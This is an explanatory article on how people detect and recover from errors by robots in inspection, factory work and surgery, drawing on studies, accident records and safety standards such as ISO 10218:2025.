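
### How people can still find a missed defect

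When a robot misses a defect, an inspector can recover more easily than a worker can from a collision, because defects usually stay where they are. But someone has to keep the evidence and have a reason to look at it again.

People can catch an inspection robot's errors by reviewing stored raw data. In aircraft manufacturing, a robot arm often moves an ultrasonic probe over a part, and inspectors review the recording afterwards. *Human-machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis* (Tunukovic, McKnight and colleagues, 2025) reports that scanning a wing cover takes about 40 minutes. Reviewing the data takes about as long if the part is sound, and may take at least an hour longer if something looks wrong.

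Inspectors usually start with a picture of the part from above, which shows the strongest echo at each point within a chosen range of depths. They examine cross-sections only where that picture looks suspicious. A defect close to the front or back surface can fall outside the chosen range and not show up in the picture. If the company kept the full recording, someone can change the range and find the defect. Otherwise, the company has to scan the part again.

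Reviewers can't find a defect in the raw data if the sensor didn't record it, for example because a photograph was blurred or an ultrasonic probe lost contact with the surface. The robot therefore also needs to record where it went and how good its data were, so that reviewers can tell an area without defects from one that it didn't inspect.

Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin use a simple calculation to argue for adding a chance to recover from failure. If a robot fails at 5 per cent of its tasks, and 5 per cent of recovery attempts also fail, only 0.25 per cent of tasks end in failure. This assumes that the two failures are independent. In the circuit board experiment, people who relied on the robot missed 34 per cent of the defects it had left out. At that rate, if a robot misses 5 per cent of defects, 1.7 per cent remain undetected after a person checks its work, nearly seven times the 0.25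 per cent in the calculation.

Software and people can also miss the same defect because it is physically hard to see, such as a crack in deep shadow. Inspectors, whether human or software, are less likely to miss the same defects if they examine the data in different forms. Tunukovic and colleagues combined three AI models, each analysing the ultrasonic data in a different form. This improved a score that reflects both missed defects and false alarms by up to 17.2 per cent over a single model. They tested the combination on two parts with 36 artificial defects, though, and Bertović warns that real defects can have more complicated shapes that are harder for software to detect.

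Bertović recommends that a second human reader should not know who the first reader was or what they found. Some companies count a supervisor's review of the first inspector's report as a second check, but this does not meet that condition. In a 1986 survey that Bertović cites, 66 per cent of inspectors thought they were unlikely to find anything another inspector had missed, an expectation that could make a second reader less careful.

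Checking someone else's work does not always make people careless. In another of Bertović's experiments, trainees who checked results supposedly from an earlier inspector found more defects than those results listed. The many errors in the earlier results may have encouraged the trainees to make up for them. Bertović had meant to include nine errors but later discovered there were 13. Even Bertović didn't have a reliable list of defects at first, because the only way to be certain what defects a part has is to cut it open.

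Two independent readers also make it possible to estimate how many defects they both missed. Suppose one engineer finds 40 cracks in a set of pictures. A colleague working separately finds 35, of which 28 are also on the first engineer's list. The estimated total is

40 × 35 / 28 = 50

Together they have found 47 different cracks, so about three are still undetected. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. The estimate is too low if some cracks are hard for everyone to see.

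The estimate fails if the colleague starts from the first engineer's marks. Suppose the colleague confirms 39 of the 40 and adds only three. The formula then gives 40 × 42 / 39, or about 43, which is the number of cracks the two have found between them. They would wrongly conclude that they had found every crack, when they had missed seven of the 50.

**Repeated inspection.** If each inspection has a 60 per cent chance of finding a particular crack, three inspections have only a 6.4 per cent chance of missing it every time. This assumes that missing the crack once doesn't make missing it again more likely. A drone that flies the same route each year will miss a crack behind a bracket every time, so varying the camera angle, lighting or method helps. Photographing the same places in the same way also helps, because an engineer can then compare the pictures and see what has changed. An inspection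 team can do both by adding new views to a fixed set.

Bertović points out that inspectors who know where their predecessors found defects, or found none, may also be swayed by those results. They could write down their own findings before opening the earlier report, and then compare the two.

**Planted defects.** A company can mix pictures of known cracks into the pictures a reader checks. If the reader finds 16 of 20 planted cracks, their detection rate is about 80 per cent. If they also find 60 real cracks, there are probably about 75 in total, so they have missed about 15. If the planted cracks are wider or clearer than the real ones, this method will overestimate the reader's detection rate.

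Planted cracks also make targets less rare, which may reduce the tendency to give up early that Wolfe and colleagues observed in their search experiments. They also give inspectors feedback on their performance. Inspectors normally hear nothing about the defects they missed, because nobody else knows about them. Bertović cites evidence that people make more effort in shared work when they learn how well they personally performed.

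## How do factory workers catch robot errors, and why is stepping in dangerous?

An engineer who overlooks a crack can usually check the pictures again, but a factory robot that starts making a mistake may repeat it on every part until someone stops it. Correcting the mistake often means entering the space where the robot moves.

Factories handle worker safety and robot errors separately. Fences, scanners and force limits protect workers automatically, while workers deal with misplaced parts, failed grips and bad welds. This works well as long as everyone stays outside the fence, but a worker who goes in to correct an error loses some of that protection.

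### How an error in the work comes to light

Some errors stop the cell automatically. When a suction gripper drops a part, air rushes in and a pressure sensor registers the change. A powered screwdriver that reaches full torque after half a turn instead of five has probably jammed the thread. In either case, the controller halts the arm and switches on a warning lamp. The worker then knows something is wrong but still has to find out what.

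Other errors don't stop the cell. A weld can look sound but be weak inside, and a bracket can sit a millimetre out of place. A worker may hear an odd noise or see a crooked part, but often the first sign is that parts don't fit together at a later station. If a cell makes one part a minute and someone measures a part every hour, as many as 60 parts may be faulty by the time a check fails. The worker then has to correct the robot and set aside every part made since the last good check.

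Collaborative robots, arms designed to share a space with people, could do more of this checking, but companies mostly buy them to move and assemble parts. *Collaborative robots for quality control* (Puttero, Verna and colleagues, 2025) found only 26 relevant academic papers on using them to check quality. Companies that do use them this way mainly use them for visual inspection during production.

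### How workers clear and restart a cell

Suppose the arm drops a bracket between two machines. Itadera and Domae (2023), in *Motion Priority Optimization Framework toward Automated and Teleoperated Robot Cooperation*, describe the usual recovery in five steps:

1. Stop all or part of the production cell.
2. Enter the robot's workspace.
3. Fix the problem, for example by removing the bracket.
4. Leave the workspace.
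5. Reset the system and restart it.

The last step can cause a new error. The program's record may still show a bracket in the gripper that is no longer there, or an empty fixture when a half-finished part is sitting in it. The worker has to make the record match what is in the cell, or the arm may crash into something on its first movement.

Itadera and Domae divide automatic error recovery into detection, diagnosis and physical repair. Factories increasingly use AI for detection and diagnosis, but most robot programs for the repair handle only specific errors, so a person still has to go in to fix the others.

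### The deaths of Robert Williams and Kenji Urada

Robert Williams, the first person known to have died in a robot accident, was correcting an automated system's error when he died. He was 25 and worked at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, where one-ton carts with mechanical arms stored and fetched castings in a five-storey storage system. On 25 January 1979 he climbed into the racks to get parts by hand. The Michigan Daily's *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983), an Associated Press report on the trial, explains that the system had been giving workers apparently wrong counts of the parts on its shelves. The family's lawyers said it had also been working too slowly.

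The carts were still running, and the arm of one hit Williams in the head. About half an hour passed before anyone found him. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, his family claimed that the robot had no safety mechanisms and made no noise to warn workers.

A jury ordered the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, to pay $10 million. Litton's spokesman said the equipment was not at fault, and the company later settled without admitting negligence. It then tried to recover the money from Ford, arguing that Ford had not sent Williams to Litton's training and had let him enter the racks without shutting the system down. In 1989 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that Litton could not recover it. Justice Levin, who wrote the opinion, described the equipment that struck Williams as malfunctioning.

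Workers had noticed that the counts were wrong, so the failure came later. Getting the parts by hand was a sensible way to correct the system's output, but someone needed to stop the carts first.

Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker, died on 4 July 1981 at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan, while checking a robot that had malfunctioned. Opening the barrier around the robot would have cut its power, but Urada jumped over the barrier instead. He then apparently started the robot by accident, and it pinned him against another machine. Accounts differ on whether the arm crushed him or stabbed him in the back.

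His colleagues saw what was happening but could not help, because they were unfamiliar with the controls and did not know that opening the fence would switch the robot off (Posch, 2026, *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*). Investigators concluded that the workers did not know the machines well enough and that regulation was insufficient. The plant removed the robot and put fences as high as a person around the other two.

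Nobody can say whether a quicker stop would have saved Urada. His colleagues easily noticed the danger, and the equipment needed to stop the robot was in front of them, but they didn't know how to use it. Someone could have taught them in a minute. Japan's safety rules now require employers to make sure that people teaching a robot, or someone supervising them, can stop it in an accident, and to set out procedures for accidents and restarts.

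### What accident records show

The two deaths fit a wider pattern. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) analysed accidents with industrial robots in Japan and found that the most common cause was people entering the robot's working area for maintenance or inspection. In 1977, a Japanese researcher described 18 injuries in which unauthorised entry was an important factor.

The most detailed cases also involve people who went in to deal with a problem:

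- A worker climbed over a conveyor to remove a defective part, and the robot crushed him.
- Another stepped between a robot and a planing machine, and switched the robot back on before he was clear of it.
- A third died when a colleague started a welding robot without knowing that he was inside its working area.

Accident counts can understate the danger of maintaining robots and clearing faults, because people spend little time on these tasks. Suppose they take up 5 per cent of the hours that people work around robots but account for half of the injuries. An hour of these tasks is then 19 times as dangerous as an hour of other work around robots. To make this comparison, a factory needs to record how long people spend inside its robot cells as well as the number of injuries.

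A robot that has stopped may still be dangerous. In February 1996, two employees of a gas supplier were visiting an American foundry when a robot pouring molten aluminium unexpectedly stopped. According to OSHA's *Employee killed when burned by robotic hot metal pourer*, the head of maintenance, who was escorting them, left them at the pouring area. One of them died of burns from the pourer. The visitors were not there to repair anything, so a safe procedure has to cover bystanders as well as the person looking for the fault.

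### Did the workers or the machines cause the accidents?

In 1985, the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, attributed most robot accidents to human error. It cited a Japanese mechanic's 1981 death and argued that people could avoid most accidents if they were more aware of the risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*. It also wanted designers to build protection into the machines.

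The Los Angeles Times' *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots* reports that robots had killed ten people in nine years, according to 1987 figures from Japan's Labour Ministry. Six died when a robot moved unexpectedly, such as by turning left instead of right. One was repairing an arm when it shot upwards and hit him. These workers may have been wrong to stand where they did, but human error seems an incomplete explanation because the robots had also gone wrong.

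A 1984 death in the United States shows how closely the two causes can be connected. A 34-year-old man operated a die-casting system in which a robot handled metal castings in a 27-step cycle that took about a minute. A safety rail surrounded the system, and opening its gate stopped the robot. But CDC's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* describes an 81-centimetre gap between the gate and the die-casting machine, and a 48-centimetre gap at the other end of the rail. The man either climbed the rail or walked through a gap. He was carrying an air gun, so several colleagues thought he had gone in to clean scrap metal off the floor.

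The back end of the robot pinned him against a steel pole. According to NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, he apparently thought this area was safe because the arm did not reach it. Colleagues heard air hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before they found him.

The worker had completed a week of robotics training only three weeks earlier, as Posch notes, so telling him again to be careful might have achieved little. Closing the gaps would have made it harder to enter without stopping the robot. NIOSH recommended gates that stop the robot when they open, with motion sensors, light curtains or floor sensors as a backup in case someone gets in another way.

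### Why an open gate may not be enough

An interlock is a switch that stops a machine when a gate or door opens. It detects whether the door is open, but someone can still be inside the cell when the door is closed. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, based on the official entry for the accident, describes an American worker who entered a machine to troubleshoot a laser in February 2019 and closed the interlocked door. The robotic arm struck the worker, who was hospitalized. If closing the door allowed the arm to move again, the interlock worked as designed but didn't protect the person inside.

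Lockout deals with this problem. The worker turns off every source of energy, puts a padlock on the switch and keeps the key. They then make any stored energy safe, for example by draining compressed air or supporting a raised robot arm, and try to start the machine to check that it stays off. If three people go in, each adds a lock, and nobody can restart the machine until all three have removed theirs.

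An emergency stop protects workers less than lockout does, because someone else can reset it. Lockout would have prevented the accident in which a colleague started the welding robot, and it would probably also have saved Williams and Urada.

But a worker cannot find every fault with the power off. If an arm shakes only when it moves, someone has to watch it move. Workers then depend on the slow speed and the enabling switch described earlier, but they are still close to a live robot. The safest option is often to watch from outside the fence, through a window or a camera, and go in only after locking the power off.

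Lockout takes time, which gives workers a strong reason to skip it. Suppose a part jams 12 times in a shift. Reaching over the fence to clear it takes 20 seconds, while a full shutdown and restart takes five minutes. Over the shift, reaching over loses four minutes of production and shutting down loses an hour. If a manager insists on both lockout and the full production target, the worker cannot meet both demands and will probably give up whichever one nobody measures.

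US rules exempt some small, routine jobs during production from full lockout, provided that other measures protect the worker. The exemption makes people more likely to follow the procedure for larger jobs, but they have to judge which jobs are small. Preventing jams helps more, and so does a chute that carries dropped parts out of the cell, because then nobody has a reason to go in.

### What ISO 10218:2025 changed

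ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, has one part for companies that make robots and another for complete systems and the companies that install them. The 2025 edition added rules for collaborative work that were previously in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. It also states requirements for the reliability of safety functions, which the earlier edition had left partly implicit, and addresses cybersecurity where an intrusion could make a robot unsafe.

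The new edition refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots. An arm that stops gently when it touches someone may be safe carrying a sponge but not a knife. The company installing it therefore has to assess the arm, the tool, the part and the task together.

Designers can protect people without a fence by limiting the force and pressure of any contact, with different limits for different parts of the body. They can also keep the robot and the person apart by measuring the distance between them. Suppose a scanner and robot together need half a second to detect a person and stop the arm. In that time, someone walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 80 centimetres, and an arm coming the other way at 1 metre a second covers up to 50. This process has to begin while they are still at least 1.3 metres apart, and the designer adds a margin for measurement errors.

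Like a light curtain, both methods work without the person having to notice anything. They also make it easier to intervene, because someone can pick up a dropped part without shutting down the whole cell. However, Itadera and Domae observed in 2023 that few factories had adopted this way of working. Limiting a robot's force usually means slowing it down, so it doesn't suit a heavy arm that has to weld a car body every minute.

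Where people can walk inside a fenced cell, the system also has to prevent a restart while they are there. A door interlock alone would not detect a worker who has closed the door behind them. The reset button usually goes outside the fence, where whoever presses it can see the whole cell. If a machine blocks the view, sensors inside can check for people.

### Approving each step of a bolting job

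The bolting robot introduced at the beginning avoids entry altogether, because its operator can correct it from a distance. Pagliara and colleagues designed it for places such as nuclear facilities, where sending in a person is undesirable even when the robot is switched off. It works through six steps:

1. **Approach:** the arm moves close enough for its camera to see the bolt.
2. **Identification:** a vision system estimates where the centre of the bolt is.
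3. **Coupling:** the arm fits its socket over the bolt.
4. **Tightening:** the motor turns the socket until it measures the required torque.
5. **Releasing:** the motor turns back slightly to free the socket.
6. **Distancing:** the arm withdraws to a safe position.

The operator accepts or repeats each step and can take manual control at any point. The software can recognise some basic faults, but the operator is mainly responsible for catching faults. If either finds one, the robot first returns to its last known safe state.

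In the test with the broken socket motor, the operator needed between 3 and 10 seconds after stopping the arm to line the stylus up with the socket and take control. That would be far too slow to prevent a collision, but the arm is already standing still, so only the stop has to happen in time. A supervisor who had to take over a moving arm would not have this extra time.

The tests did not measure how quickly or how often people notice faults. All the manual trials used the same experienced operator and one size of bolt, and the researchers simulated the vision system. The control link also had a very short delay, so the operator could feel contact with the bolt almost immediately, which would be harder over a long-distance connection.

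Checking every step can also conflict with saving labour. Pagliara and colleagues suggest that one operator could supervise several robots, since each needs help only when something goes wrong. But someone still has to approve the steps that go right. If each approval takes three seconds, the six approvals for each bolt add 18 seconds to a job that takes about five seconds, by their figures for a comparable autonomous system. For every 100 bolts, the operator would give 600 approvals, nearly all for steps without errors, and might start approving them without looking.

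Asking for approval only before steps that are hard to undo would reduce this problem. A wrong position is easy to correct before the socket touches the bolt, but an overtightened bolt may need replacing.

Handing the job back to people isn't necessarily better. In a study that Pagliara and colleagues cite, 67.6 per cent of participants made a mistake, such as using the wrong order or torque setting, when they tightened five bolts by hand with a calibrated wrench. A robot that occasionally needs help could still produce more reliable joints, as long as someone notices when it does.

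### Sending problems to people elsewhere

People can wait for the robot to call them instead of approving every step. Pagliara and colleagues describe an automatic detector that another team tested on ten real industrial parts. It recognised five kinds of fastening failure without a mistake. The robot retried on its own after only one kind, when a step took too long. For the other four it called a person, but the design did not specify how that person would see the problem or control the robot.

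Itadera and Domae propose adding a second robot arm to the cell, which a person steers remotely to pick up dropped parts. In their design, nobody has to enter the cell and the production robots don't have to stop. When two arms are about to collide, software sets a priority value between 0 (the production robot goes first) and 1 (the recovery robot goes first). Always choosing 1 removes the dropped part soonest but slows production most. The software therefore searches for the rule that lets the production robots complete the most tasks while the recovery robot still removes the part within a set time.

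This could remove the most dangerous step in clearing a cell. But in the simulation that Itadera and Domae used to find the rule, both arms only had to reach for target positions. Picking up a greasy bracket from behind a machine is harder, and a person might still have to go in if the recovery arm gets stuck. Their work supports the idea of sharing the space, but doesn't show how often a remote worker could clear a fault.

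The number of robot cells one remote worker can look after depends mainly on how often the robots need help. Operators at the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment in England, bolted components by remote control. Pagliara and colleagues report that the operators took a median of 163 to 240 seconds per bolt, depending on their experience. Small misalignments caused most of the delays, which lasted from 12 seconds to more than ten minutes.

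Suppose a robot takes five seconds per operation, and each call for help occupies a worker for four minutes.

| Calls for help | Working time between calls | Share of the worker's time per cell | Share for ten cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 operations | 83 minutes | 4.6% | 46% |
| 1 in 100 operations | 8 minutes | 32% | More than one worker can provide |

At the higher rate, even three cells would take up nearly all of the worker's time. Calls also come at irregular intervals, so two cells may need help at once. One then has to wait, which is acceptable if it is holding a bracket but not if it is holding hot metal.

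The same calculation is useful for judging humanoid robots and arms that learn their movements from examples. A company might advertise that its robot completes 99.5 per cent of its tasks without help. If the robot does one task every 30 seconds, that means about five interventions in an eight-hour shift, or one every 100 minutes, so the factory still needs someone nearby or on call.

An intervention rate also depends on how well people notice errors. If a robot makes 20 errors in a shift and the attendant catches five, the company can report five interventions in 960 tasks. If a more careful attendant catches all 20, the same robot looks four times worse. A buyer should therefore ask who counted the interventions, whether the count includes help from remote staff, and how many faulty parts turned up in a later, independent check of the finished products.

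## How do clinicians catch and correct the errors of medical robots?

A surgical team has to deal with a robot's error while the instruments are still inside the patient, whereas a factory can set doubtful parts aside and check them later. With most surgical robots, the surgeon controls every movement. Robots that guide a drill along a plan, or that operate by themselves in the laboratory, leave the surgeon with less to do and fewer ways to notice that something is wrong.

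### What the surgeon can perceive from the console

The surgeon at the console sees a magnified, three-dimensional picture from a camera inside the patient, and can easily notice if an instrument in the picture moves differently from their hand. The surgeon cannot see an instrument's shaft pressing on the bowel outside the camera's view, or two robot arms about to collide above the patient. The assistant at the bedside can see the arms and warn the surgeon.

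Most surgical robots also give the surgeon no sense of touch. Surgeons therefore judge by eye how hard they are pulling on tissue, which makes it easier to injure a vessel or organ by accident, according to *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026). The paper names one exception, the 2024 version of Intuitive Surgical's widely used da Vinci robot. A rival robot, the Senhance, also transmits forces to the surgeon's hands, according to *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* (Abendstein, Prugger and colleagues, 2024).

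Surgeons who sit away from the patient may also be slower to recognise bleeding or a perforated organ. Some injuries show no signs until after the operation. In one American case listed by Keenan and colleagues, a woman died of sepsis after a robotic hysterectomy because nobody had detected a hole in her bowel, and the court awarded about $5 million. The first sign of such an injury may be a fever days later, so a ward nurse with no experience of the robot may be the one who notices it.

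### When the console shows a fault

The robot's safety system detects some faults, puts the robot into a safe state and raises an error code. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes recoverable errors, which the team can clear by resetting the system before carrying on, from non-recoverable errors, which end the robotic part of the operation.

Alemzadeh and colleagues describe a chest operation in which an electronic component failed and caused a non-recoverable error. The surgeon decided to work the camera by hand instead of switching to another technique. The operation became very long, the gas that holds the body cavity open escaped, and the patient was injured. The team knew about the fault, so a clearer alarm would probably not have helped. Alemzadeh and colleagues point to poor training and troubleshooting procedures, and possibly to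 the surgeon's decision.

Some robots also warn the surgeon before a problem stops the work. The Senhance shows a warning when an arm may be running out of room to move. Abendstein and colleagues recorded limited motion in 75 of 295 hysterectomies and report that experienced surgeons can work around it. But 74 of those cases were at one of the study's two hospitals, where the problem arose in nearly a third of operations. Surgeons who see a warning that often may start to ignore it.

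### Taking the robot away from the patient

Conversion means switching from robotic surgery to another technique during an operation. The surgeon may continue with hand-held keyhole instruments or make a large incision. Either way, the team usually has to undock the robot first, which means detaching its arms from the patient and moving it away.

Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026), in *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, asked 52 people from operating teams in ten countries how to do this in an emergency. Of these, 35 had been through at least one emergency undocking, but only 28 worked in a unit with a written procedure for it. After several rounds of voting, at least 80 per cent of those who gave an opinion agreed on each of 37 statements. When there is time to work in order, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

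1. The surgeon announces the undocking and says which arms to remove. The others confirm the message and stop all non-essential work.
2. If an instrument is holding a bleeding vessel closed, the surgeon names that arm, and the team repeats aloud that nobody may touch it.
3. The team straightens the other instruments, releases them from the tissue and withdraws them before detaching the arms.
4. Someone controls the bleeding another way, with a hand-held instrument or through an open incision. Only then does the team remove the last arm.
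5. Staff roll the robot away while watching that it clears the patient, and the surgeon scrubs and comes to the table.

The surgical team detaches the robot's arms before moving it because moving it with an arm still attached could tear tissue. If the patient's heart stops or nobody can control the bleeding, the team removes the instruments at once. A trained bedside assistant may then open the abdomen and pack it to slow the bleeding before the surgeon has scrubbed.

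The panel's lowest level of agreement, 83 per cent, was on whether the surgeon should stop operating as soon as the team decides to undock, even if the patient is still bleeding. The doubt is understandable, since the surgeon may be seconds from clamping the vessel.

Nearly everyone on Ryan and colleagues' expert panel agreed that in the most urgent cases the bedside team should not start removing instruments until the surgeon tells them to. This prevents an assistant from pulling a clamp off a vessel, but it makes the whole team wait for the surgeon, who is farthest from the patient and may be the last to realise how bad things are. The agreed steps are expert opinion, and the researchers chose their order without a panel vote.

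### How quickly teams can do it

In *Emergency Undocking Curriculum in Robotic Surgery*, Ballas, Cesta and colleagues (2019) had 21 gynaecologists and trainees operate on a dummy until a vessel began to bleed heavily. They took an average of 139 seconds from recognising the emergency to opening the abdomen. Four weeks later, after training, they averaged 89 seconds. If a vessel bled at half a litre a minute, a patient would lose about 1.2 litres in 139 seconds and 0.7 litres in 89 seconds.

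The participants knew that the course was about undocking quickly, and actors playing the rest of the team followed the surgeon's orders. The drill therefore tested how well surgeons gave orders, and a real team might be slower to carry them out. Even after training, the typical participant completed only five of seven critical actions.

*Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery* (Hübler, Hensel and colleagues, 2026) tested complete teams with a simulated cardiac arrest. Six teams in Dresden did the drill twice on one day, with a debriefing and an emergency flowchart in between, and again without warning three to five months later.

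| Average time | First drill | Third drill |
|---|---|---|
| From cardiac arrest to start of undocking | 18.5 seconds | 7.2 seconds |
| Undocking | 29.7 seconds | 33.0 seconds |
| From end of undocking to chest compressions* | 19.8 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| From cardiac arrest to chest compressions | 58.2 seconds | 31.8 seconds |

*Excludes five drills in which compressions began before undocking ended.

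The teams saved time by starting to detach the robot sooner and by having someone ready to begin compressions afterwards, but they did not get faster at detaching it. In the first drill, two of the six teams called for help from outside the room, and two turned on the lights, which are usually off during robotic surgery. By the third drill, five called for help and all six turned on the lights. The slowest attempt took 106 seconds, and with so few teams, one slow attempt can change an average a lot.

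Teams took 21 seconds to undock a da Vinci robot and 41 seconds to undock Medtronic's Hugo, but they started chest compressions about equally soon with both. In five of the nine Hugo drills, someone started compressions while one or two arms were still attached, after the team had withdrawn all the instruments. Hübler and colleagues do not recommend this as a rule, because checking that the robot has been moved away is easier than checking that no instrument is left inside the patient.

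*Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery*, a review, describes another drill, in which practice cut one group's time to convert to open surgery by 55 per cent over 20 simulations. Doing steps in the wrong order contributed to 70 per cent of the errors, and people getting in each other's way and losing sterility contributed to half.

All these times come from simulations. The Dresden group timed routine undocking on real patients at 4.0 minutes with the da Vinci and 5.6 minutes with the Hugo. A team in a real emergency would hurry but would also have to protect living tissue. Records of real emergencies rarely include exact times, so the drills are better evidence that training helps than of how long a real conversion takes.

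### What the accident reports can show

Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed 10,624 reports on surgical robots that the FDA received between 2000 and 2013. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. In 1,104 of them (10.4 per cent), the surgical team interrupted the operation. Teams restarted the system in 3.1 per cent of all reports, switched to surgery without the robot in 7.3 per cent and rescheduled the operation in 2.5 per cent. These figures add up to more than 10.4 per cent because some teams did two of these things, such as restarting the robot and then switching anyway.

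None of these percentages is a share of operations. American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in those years, and the reports include 780 conversions, or about one in 2,200 operations. The true rate is higher, because many faults go unreported. In hospitals that counted problems in their own operations, a fault led to conversion in an average of 0.9 per cent of operations, or about one in 110. Their average malfunction rate was 3 per cent, roughly six times the rate in the reports.

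The reports are more useful for comparing what teams did after different faults.

| Fault | Reports | Restarted | Converted | Rescheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System error | 536 | 43% | 62% | 25% |
| Lost or blurred picture | 275 | 19% | 53% | 34% |
| Instrument moved without a command, or failed to work | 1,078 | 3% | 9% | 2% |
| Broken or burnt piece fell into the patient | 1,557 | 0.2% | 2% | 0.3% |

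Teams usually stopped using the robot when they lost control of it or could no longer see. After a piece broke off, they could generally search for it with the robot still in place. But faults that rarely end an operation can still be dangerous. For example, instruments that moved or failed unexpectedly were linked to 52 injuries and two deaths.

Teams found 1,019 of the malfunctions before the operation began, and only 22 of these led them to reschedule or convert to another type of surgery. Checking the robot before the first incision therefore seems to catch faults with little disruption, since the team can still replace a part without a patient on the robot.

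These figures are out of date, because both the robots and the reporting have changed. The number of reports jumped in 2013 after the manufacturer changed its reporting practice and the press took an interest. Newer analyses cover other robots. In *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia*, Rowe and Rowe (2026) found 140 reports on joint replacement robots from July 2012 to December 2025. The ROSA had 46 reports and the MAKO had 45, but these counts don't show that the two are equally safe, because surgeons may have used one far more than the other. In *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) studied American reports on robotic hip replacement from 2017 to 2021 and classed 304 of the 546 events as hardware failures during surgery.

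Counting every operation avoids the problem. Of the 295 hysterectomies that Abendstein and colleagues followed, surgeons converted three, or 1 per cent. One conversion followed a bladder injury, and the other two were mainly due to difficult anatomy. A conversion is therefore often a sound decision by the surgeon rather than a sign that the robot failed. A hospital that treats every conversion as a failure may encourage surgeons to keep using the robot for too long.

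### When the whole plan has shifted

Some robots hold or guide a tool along a planned path. In spine surgery, they help surgeons place screws through the pedicles, narrow bridges of bone beside the spinal canal. *Robotic-Assisted Spinal Instrumentation from C1 to S1* (Mirza, Rauf and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Queen's Hospital in Romford, England, uses one. The team fixes tracking markers to the patient's spine or pelvis, and software matches the patient's position to a CT scan. The surgeon plans each screw on the scan and moves the robot arm over the entry point. The tip of the arm lines itself up with the planned path, and the surgeon drills through a guide in the tip.

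Matching the patient to the scan is called registration. It gives the software a rule for converting any point in the scan into a point in the room:

point in the room = R × point in the scan + t

R rotates the scan to match the way the patient is lying, and t slides it into place. If someone knocks the markers by 3 millimetres after registration, t is wrong by that amount and every planned hole moves 3 millimetres. If R is wrong by one degree, the error grows with distance from the centre of rotation, reaching 1.7 millimetres at 10 centimetres and 3.5 millimetres at 20. A screw 5 millimetres thick in a pedicle 8 millimetres wide leaves 1.5 millimetres of bone on each side, so any of these errors could push it through the bone.

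The screen looks right throughout because the software uses the same wrong rule to draw the drill on the scan. The surgeon sees the drill in the middle of the pedicle while the real drill is cutting through the edge.

The surgeon can find the error by checking the software against a point whose position they can confirm without it. They touch a tracked pointer to a bony landmark that they can see or feel, such as the tip of one of the ridges along the back of the spine, and check where the pointer appears on the screen. If it appears above the bone or inside it, the registration is wrong.

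If the registration is rotated, a landmark near the centre of the rotation can look right while a vertebra 20 centimetres away is well out of place, so the surgeon should also check close to the planned hole. Touching a smooth, flat surface reveals a shift into or out of the bone but not a shift along the surface. Touching a sharp point, or several surfaces that face different ways, works better. The surgeon also has to repeat the check after anyone leans on the patient or bumps the markers. An X-ray with the drill in place is a further check, because it shows the drill and the bone together without relying on registration.

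The Romford team recorded what went wrong in its first 50 robotic operations. It abandoned the robot or converted to another technique in 2 of the 39 operations with data on this outcome (5.1 per cent, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 16.9 per cent). The system malfunctioned in 1 of 48 operations (2.1 per cent, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 10.9 per cent).

The paper's abstract gives a rate of 4 per cent (the two cases out of all 50 patients), which assumes that nothing went wrong in the 11 operations without a record. The team added items to its checklist as the programme developed, so the missing records are probably from early operations, when the team had the least practice.

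The team recorded no inaccurate registrations in 48 operations. The same statistical method gives an upper limit of about 7 per cent for the error rate, and the team could count only errors that somebody noticed. No patient needed a screw repositioned, but the operating surgeon reviewed the images, some of which were plain X-rays, and no independent reader graded how accurately the screws were placed.

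After about the 30th operation, the median number of X-ray images fell from 151 per operation to 16. Mirza and colleagues suggest that growing skill may explain the drop, although later operations also tended to involve fewer vertebrae. Taking fewer images exposes staff to less radiation, but it may also give the surgeon fewer chances to discover that the plan has shifted.

### How much surgical robots do by themselves

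Researchers often rate the autonomy of surgical robots on a scale from 0 to 5, which *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Gastric Cancer Surgery* compares to the scale for self-driving cars.

| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The surgeon makes every movement | Instruments copy the surgeon's hands |
| 1 | The robot steadies or restricts the surgeon's tool | An arm holds a drill guide on a planned line |
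| 2 | The robot carries out a task that the surgeon defines and starts | A robot cuts bone to an approved plan |
| 3 | The robot proposes plans, the surgeon chooses one, and the robot carries it out | A robot suggests where to place a row of stitches, then sews them |
| 4 | The robot makes decisions and operates while a surgeon supervises | A robot removes a gallbladder while a surgeon watches |
| 5 | The robot operates without a surgeon | None in use |

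The review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* reports that most commercial surgical robots are still at Level 0. The FDA similarly says that the devices it has cleared for robotically assisted surgery cannot operate without direct human control. However, the boundaries between levels are blurred. The da Vinci filters out the tremor in a surgeon's hands, which could count as Level 1, and the Romford robot lines up its own tip but leaves the drilling to the surgeon.

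### A robot that corrects its own mistakes

The clearest demonstration of a higher level of autonomy is SRT-H, an experimental system that uses two AI models to control a da Vinci robot. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the system on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, and it succeeded on all eight without human intervention.

The robot did only part of a gallbladder removal, the stage in which a surgeon clips and cuts the duct and artery. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, describes how two models guided the robot through the 17 steps. Every three seconds, the first model used recent camera images to choose the next step and judge whether the robot needed to correct itself. It gave its instruction in words, such as an order to move the right arm to the right, and the second model turned this into about two seconds of movement.

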